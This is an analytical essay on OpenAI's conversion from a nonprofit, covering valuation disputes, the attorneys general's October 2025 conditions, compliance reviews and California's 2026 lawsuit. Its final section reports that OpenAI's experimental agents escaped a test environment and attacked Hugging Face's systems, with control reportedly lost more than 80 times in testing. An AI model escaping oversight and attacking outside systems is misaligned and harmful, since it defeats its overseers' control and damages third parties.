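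The remedies could also conflict. A nonprofit that kept control but shared nearly all its directors with the company would meet Not For Private Gain's main demand but leave the San Francisco Foundation's complaint unresolved. A rich foundation with an independent board and no say over the company would resolve that complaint without meeting Not For Private Gain's main demand.

Takagi did not compare these proposals with his film story, but they correspond fairly well to its three options. The December plan resembles the charity resigning as manager and keeping its shares. Public Citizen's premium for control and the coalition's independent valuation both fit the option in which the charity's stake is sold and the money goes to a charity that no longer depends on the investors. Not For Private Gain wanted the equivalent of the charity staying as manager and insisting on the documentary. Dissolving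 the nonprofit has no equivalent in the story.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied to the petitioners in a letter to Bonta on 15 May 2025. It denied breaching a charitable trust and said it had complied with the law. According to OpenAI, the founders chose a charity in 2015 because they believed it was the most effective way to pursue the mission, which had remained the organisation's "North Star".

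The denial is more plausible than the petitioners allowed. If the company had paid the charity a fair price, Takagi's reasoning would support OpenAI. Even if it had not, a court would have to decide how much of the technology built with investors' money belonged to the charitable trust, and the petitioners could not determine that from public documents. OpenAI could also argue that the capped-profit structure had given the nonprofit a claim on future wealth that no donor could have provided.

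OpenAI also had a strong case that it needed capital. Training leading AI models costs far more than charities can normally raise, and a nonprofit cannot sell ownership shares in itself. That need was a reason to change what investors get, but it did not settle what the nonprofit should receive in return or show that the nonprofit had to give up control. If investors objected mainly to the profit caps, OpenAI could have offered them ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in charge. It had changed its plan along these lines by the time it wrote to Bonta.

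### What the figures measured

Estimates of the nonprofit's interest varied tenfold, partly because they covered different things and partly because OpenAI's value was rising so fast.

| Figure | Who put it forward | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Public Citizen | The nonprofit's interest in the company |
| $97.4 billion | A group of investors led by Musk | A price for the nonprofit's stake and the control that came with it |
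| $100 billion | OpenAI, in a later version of its plan | Shares that the nonprofit would hold while keeping control |
| Up to $300 billion | EyesOnOpenAI, the San Francisco Foundation's coalition | All the assets that the coalition regarded as charitable |

The lowest figure, $30 billion, looks cautious. It is about 19% of the $157 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2024. Horwitz and colleagues put control alone at 20% to 40% of a company's value, or roughly $31 billion to $63 billion at that valuation. On that basis, $30 billion would barely pay for control and would leave nothing for the nonprofit's right to profits above the investors' caps.

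Musk's group made its offer on 10 February 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* says the group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake in the company and would have let the nonprofit keep its existing mission. Toberoff told Fortune (2025) that the charity had to be paid for losing "control over the most transformative technology of our time". The bid was 62% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, but the SoftBank round in March 2025 valued the company at $300 billion, more than three times the bid.

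Two days after the bid, Musk's lawyers weakened it as evidence of a market price. They told a court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI stopped its conversion and took the "for sale" sign off its assets, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A buyer who mainly wants an asset does not usually offer to withdraw if the owner keeps it. OpenAI's board rejected the bid within the week. The offer still made a low price harder to defend, because directors who later accepted much less for the same rights would have had to explain to two attorneys general why they had turned down $97.4 billion in cash for the charity.

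LeadingAge Ohio's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance* (2025) reported the coalition's figure of $300 billion, which matches the valuation of the whole company in the SoftBank round. The coalition seems to assume that everything OpenAI owned was charitable, including what investors had paid for. That is hard to reconcile with the investors' contracts, which entitled them to profits up to their caps. The figure is probably too high as a legal claim, but it gives an idea of how much wealth depended on the charity's original decision to let investors in.

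The $100 billion stake cannot be compared directly with Musk's offer, because the nonprofit would hold it without selling control. Public Citizen still urged both attorneys general to reject it, because the group believed the company already controlled the nonprofit. Shares worth $100 billion would do little for the public if the company's leaders decided how the nonprofit used them.

### The May 2025 reversal

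On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and holding discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The for-profit company would still become a PBC with ordinary shares. The Delaware attorney general's office later gave the two offices more of the credit, saying OpenAI changed course after their "engagement and prompting". WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduced that account.

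The attorneys general probably had the most influence, since only they could have sued on the public's behalf before the SoftBank deadline. But their discussions with OpenAI were private, so it is hard to know how much they demanded and how much OpenAI offered. The petitioners had at least given both offices detailed arguments for refusing the December plan and made it harder for them to accept the plan quietly.

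With the nonprofit keeping control, OpenAI's plan was closest to the option in Takagi's story where the vaping charity remains the manager. But in that option the charity also keeps the governing documents that put its purpose first. OpenAI was about to replace its operating agreement, which put the mission ahead of profit, and become a public benefit corporation, whose directors only have to balance the two.

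Not For Private Gain therefore wrote to the attorneys general again that month. Its signatories thought the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but said OpenAI had published too few details to judge. They assessed what would happen if OpenAI adopted Delaware law's ordinary rules and made no further promises. Under those rules, a controlling shareholder's main power is to elect and remove directors. It does not run the company day to day and normally cannot order the board to delay a product over a safety concern. The nonprofit could replace directors who refused, but that is a slow and disruptive response to an urgent risk.

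The plan would also change enforcement. In *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, Page Hedley, who co-wrote the April letter, discussed with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) why nonprofit control was legally enforceable. But an attorney general's power over a charity's directors does not extend to a PBC's duty to balance its public benefit against profit. Only shareholders can sue over that duty, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. If the nonprofit did not use its rights as a shareholder, the other investors would have little reason to sue on behalf of humanity.

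The San Francisco Foundation's coalition continued to campaign for independent governance. It met Bonta in May and wrote to him again in June, asking him to investigate the nonprofit's structure. Nonprofit Quarterly reported the coalition's concern that if the nonprofit's and the company's boards overlapped too much, "it becomes hard to tell whose interests are being served." OpenAI had agreed that the nonprofit would control the company, but it had not said how many of the nonprofit's directors would have no role in the company, or what they could do if the company's management ignored them.

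## The October 2025 conditions and their enforcement

Takagi has made no widely reported comment on the October 2025 conditions or their enforcement. The conditions address a question he left open in 2023 about who would make a charity's directors use their control for its mission.

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, owned by the Foundation, investors and staff. Rob Bonta's office had signed California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI the day before, and Kathleen Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection on 28 October. Both attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI kept a list of promises, nearly all of which it made to both states.

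### What OpenAI promised

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation keeps these rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

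Other shareholders can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says this takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation owns about 26% of the ordinary shares, outvoting it would take roughly nine-tenths of the rest. That protects the Foundation's choice of directors fairly well for now, but less so if new share issues reduce its percentage.

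OpenAI's most unusual promise is that on safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' interests. On everything else they balance the two, as in any PBC, even where profit and the mission may conflict. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of where they might.

A Safety and Security Committee of Foundation directors oversees this work. It can require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders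 cannot tell how much the company may decide without the committee.

The attorneys general also required that, within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its own Class N rights. California's attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and the notice period does not start until the office has all the material facts. As with California's ordinary notice rule, neither state gained a veto.

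Not For Private Gain (2026) later matched the paragraphs of the two documents. The table shows the main promises and which state obtained them.

| Promise | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Yes | Yes |
| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Yes | Yes |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt releases | Yes | Yes |
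| A second director serves only the Foundation within a year | Yes | Yes |
| 21 days' notice of changes to control or mission | Yes | Yes |
| The Foundation and the company keep their headquarters in California | Yes | No |
| 21 days' notice before either headquarters leaves California | Yes | No |

The directors' duties and the needs of the mission can override OpenAI's promise to stay in California. The promise still helps the state's attorney general, who can supervise a Delaware charity only if it does business or holds assets in California. OpenAI had disputed how far that supervision reached. In the memorandum, it agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes about the terms, so California has a contract to enforce however far its supervisory power extends.

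Elizabeth Kim signed the memorandum for California. Takagi's blog had reported on her 2017 talk about enforcement, in which she described promises filed with a court. The memorandum, by contrast, is only an agreement between the parties, so breaching it is not contempt of court, and it sets no penalty. To enforce it, California would have to sue and convince a judge that OpenAI had broken a term, and several of the terms are vague.

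### What the Foundation received

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI called this "significant additional equity" but did not disclose the number of shares.

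Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes later, higher figures from a New York Times report of 1 December 2026 on the Foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

The stake was more than four times the $30 billion that the press had reported under the December 2024 plan, and the Foundation did not have to surrender control to get it. Before the change, the nonprofit reportedly had about 2% of the company, plus all profits above the investors' caps. The new 26% stake is far better if OpenAI does moderately well, but under the old terms the nonprofit would have received every further dollar once profits passed all the caps. It now gets about 26 cents of each dollar, plus whatever the warrant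 adds. Obsolete, a publication that obtained the new company's charter, called the result "an enormous loss on the profit caps" but a relative win on governance. Outsiders cannot calculate the profit level at which the old terms would have been better, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in detail.

Delaware appears to have checked the price more independently than California did. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser and, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three aims, but its announcement does not include a valuation by Moelis or explain how the right to profits above the caps was priced.

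California's decision rested on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Bonta's office wrote that it was relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told it. This wording seems designed to protect the state, which could reopen the matter if OpenAI had left out something important. However, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a "robust investigation" over a year and a half, and the memorandum mentions advisers. Still, there was no auction, and "fair or reasonable" is a looser standard than the fair market value that Takagi and the petitioners had asked about.

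The Foundation is supposed to stop dangerous releases, but its warrant will give it more shares if the company grows quickly enough. A tenfold rise in the share price would take the company's value to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant might bias the safety committee towards speed.

### Is the control real?

The conditions look best when compared with the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the page for an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, credits the attorneys general with having "blocked that effort". Whitmer's coalition, Not For Private Gain, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the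 University of Delaware, had fewer reservations, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that a PBC was "a clear and durable vehicle" for a company with aims beyond profit.

Critics mostly doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Experts and advocates described to CalMatters, in a story published by LAist, numerous ways the company could end up making the decisions. In October 2025 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors would largely have to dismiss themselves in order to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission.

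Not For Private Gain went further, arguing that if most directors are loyal to the company, the Foundation's powers mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft, which received 27%. The attorneys general addressed divided loyalty with annual training in the directors' duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, an odd choice because it covers when directors should put the company's interests second.

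There is a case for some overlap between the boards, because directors who knew the company only from occasional briefings might miss risks that its own board would see. But a few shared directors would be enough for that, and Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings shows that a director can get information without sitting on both boards.

The two organisations are also linked financially. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the San Francisco Foundation's coalition would press the OpenAI Foundation to diversify, since nearly all its wealth is in one company's shares. Taylor presents the link as an advantage because commercial success funds charitable work. He is right that it has made the Foundation very rich, but it also means that delaying a product could reduce the Foundation's assets.

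OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and the conditions do not restore that authority. Both states did make the company adopt the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain doubted that this promise legally binds the company, since it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

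Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, rejected the whole settlement, calling it "a hastily arranged deal" that could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). The last stage was quick. OpenAI gave California formal notice on 10 and 13 October, and the state signed two weeks later. But Delaware had opened its review a year earlier, and both offices had already helped to change the plan in May.

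### The first year of compliance

In 2026, a jury rejected Musk's suit because he had sued too late, which left open whether OpenAI misused charitable assets. Musk was the most determined private challenger, and his failure to undo the deal leaves enforcement mainly to the two attorneys general. It is unclear what became of 25-0032, a proposed California ballot initiative on charitable assets.

The trial also produced the best public evidence that the safety committee is active. Kolter testified in May that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had held up others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. Without knowing which models were delayed or for how long, it is hard to judge whether the committee prevented a serious risk or merely asked for a few more days of tests.

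In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed each condition. It found or presumed OpenAI compliant with most of them, including those on the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's power to halt releases. It could only presume compliance in some cases because the meetings with the attorneys general are private and OpenAI has not published the contracts. The coalition marked as "potentially noncompliant" both the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions and the company's duty to supply the Foundation with staff and resources.

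The complaint about staff is the more convincing of the two. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no sign that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is hard to reconcile with conditions that give the Foundation the final say on safety. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's judgement would prevail if it asked for more help and the company disagreed, so a shortage of staff would partly be its directors' choice.

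The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025 and announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's holdings at close to $200 billion by then and noted that a private foundation would have to pay out 5% a year, or about $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, and the attorneys general set no minimum payout.

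The requirement for a second separate director had a clear deadline. In July OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors, but put both on both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board alone.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, treats Christiano's appointment as meeting the minimum, with two of the Foundation's 11 directors now off the company's board. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only the nonprofit. Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 and gave up the company seat. Delaware's summary requires two separate directors, which OpenAI now has. Under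 either reading, nine people still sit on both boards, so the appointment improved the Foundation's expertise more than its independence.

The independence of the other directors is also in question. According to the same review, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held Cerebras shares. The contract may still be good for OpenAI. The company's board decides which of its members are independent, so the attorneys general would have to challenge its judgement to enforce the independence condition.

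The review also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement. Not For Private Gain found no breach on this point. The condition protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording in another document would not by itself breach the condition.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

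The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without enough safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

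Although the Foundation is a defendant, the state sued under two laws that apply to businesses generally, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company that had never been a charity. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

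Bonta's choice of laws makes sense. To win under charity law, the state would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, which would require evidence of what they knew and why they acted. The directors could answer that the company had not told them, or that they had made a reasonable judgement with the information available. The usual remedies, such as removing directors or recovering charitable money, would also do little for outsiders whose computers are at risk. Under the laws he chose, Bonta can concentrate on what OpenAI did and told the public, and he avoids the argument over how far California may supervise a Delaware charity.

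Charity law had been more useful to the attorneys general a year earlier, when OpenAI needed to finish a transaction without a long dispute. They could then ask for changes to the company's structure that no consumer law would have given them. Once the deal closed, they lost most of that bargaining power. They may regain some if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it was reportedly planning to do in 2027 or sooner. However, the 21-day notice applies only if the sale involves one of the listed changes.

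California can still bring a separate case over the conditions, since Bonta reserved all his rights in the memorandum. The present suit could even help by forcing OpenAI to disclose what the safety committee knew. But it also puts the attorney general in an awkward position, because any penalties the court orders the Foundation to pay may come out of the charitable assets his office is supposed to protect.
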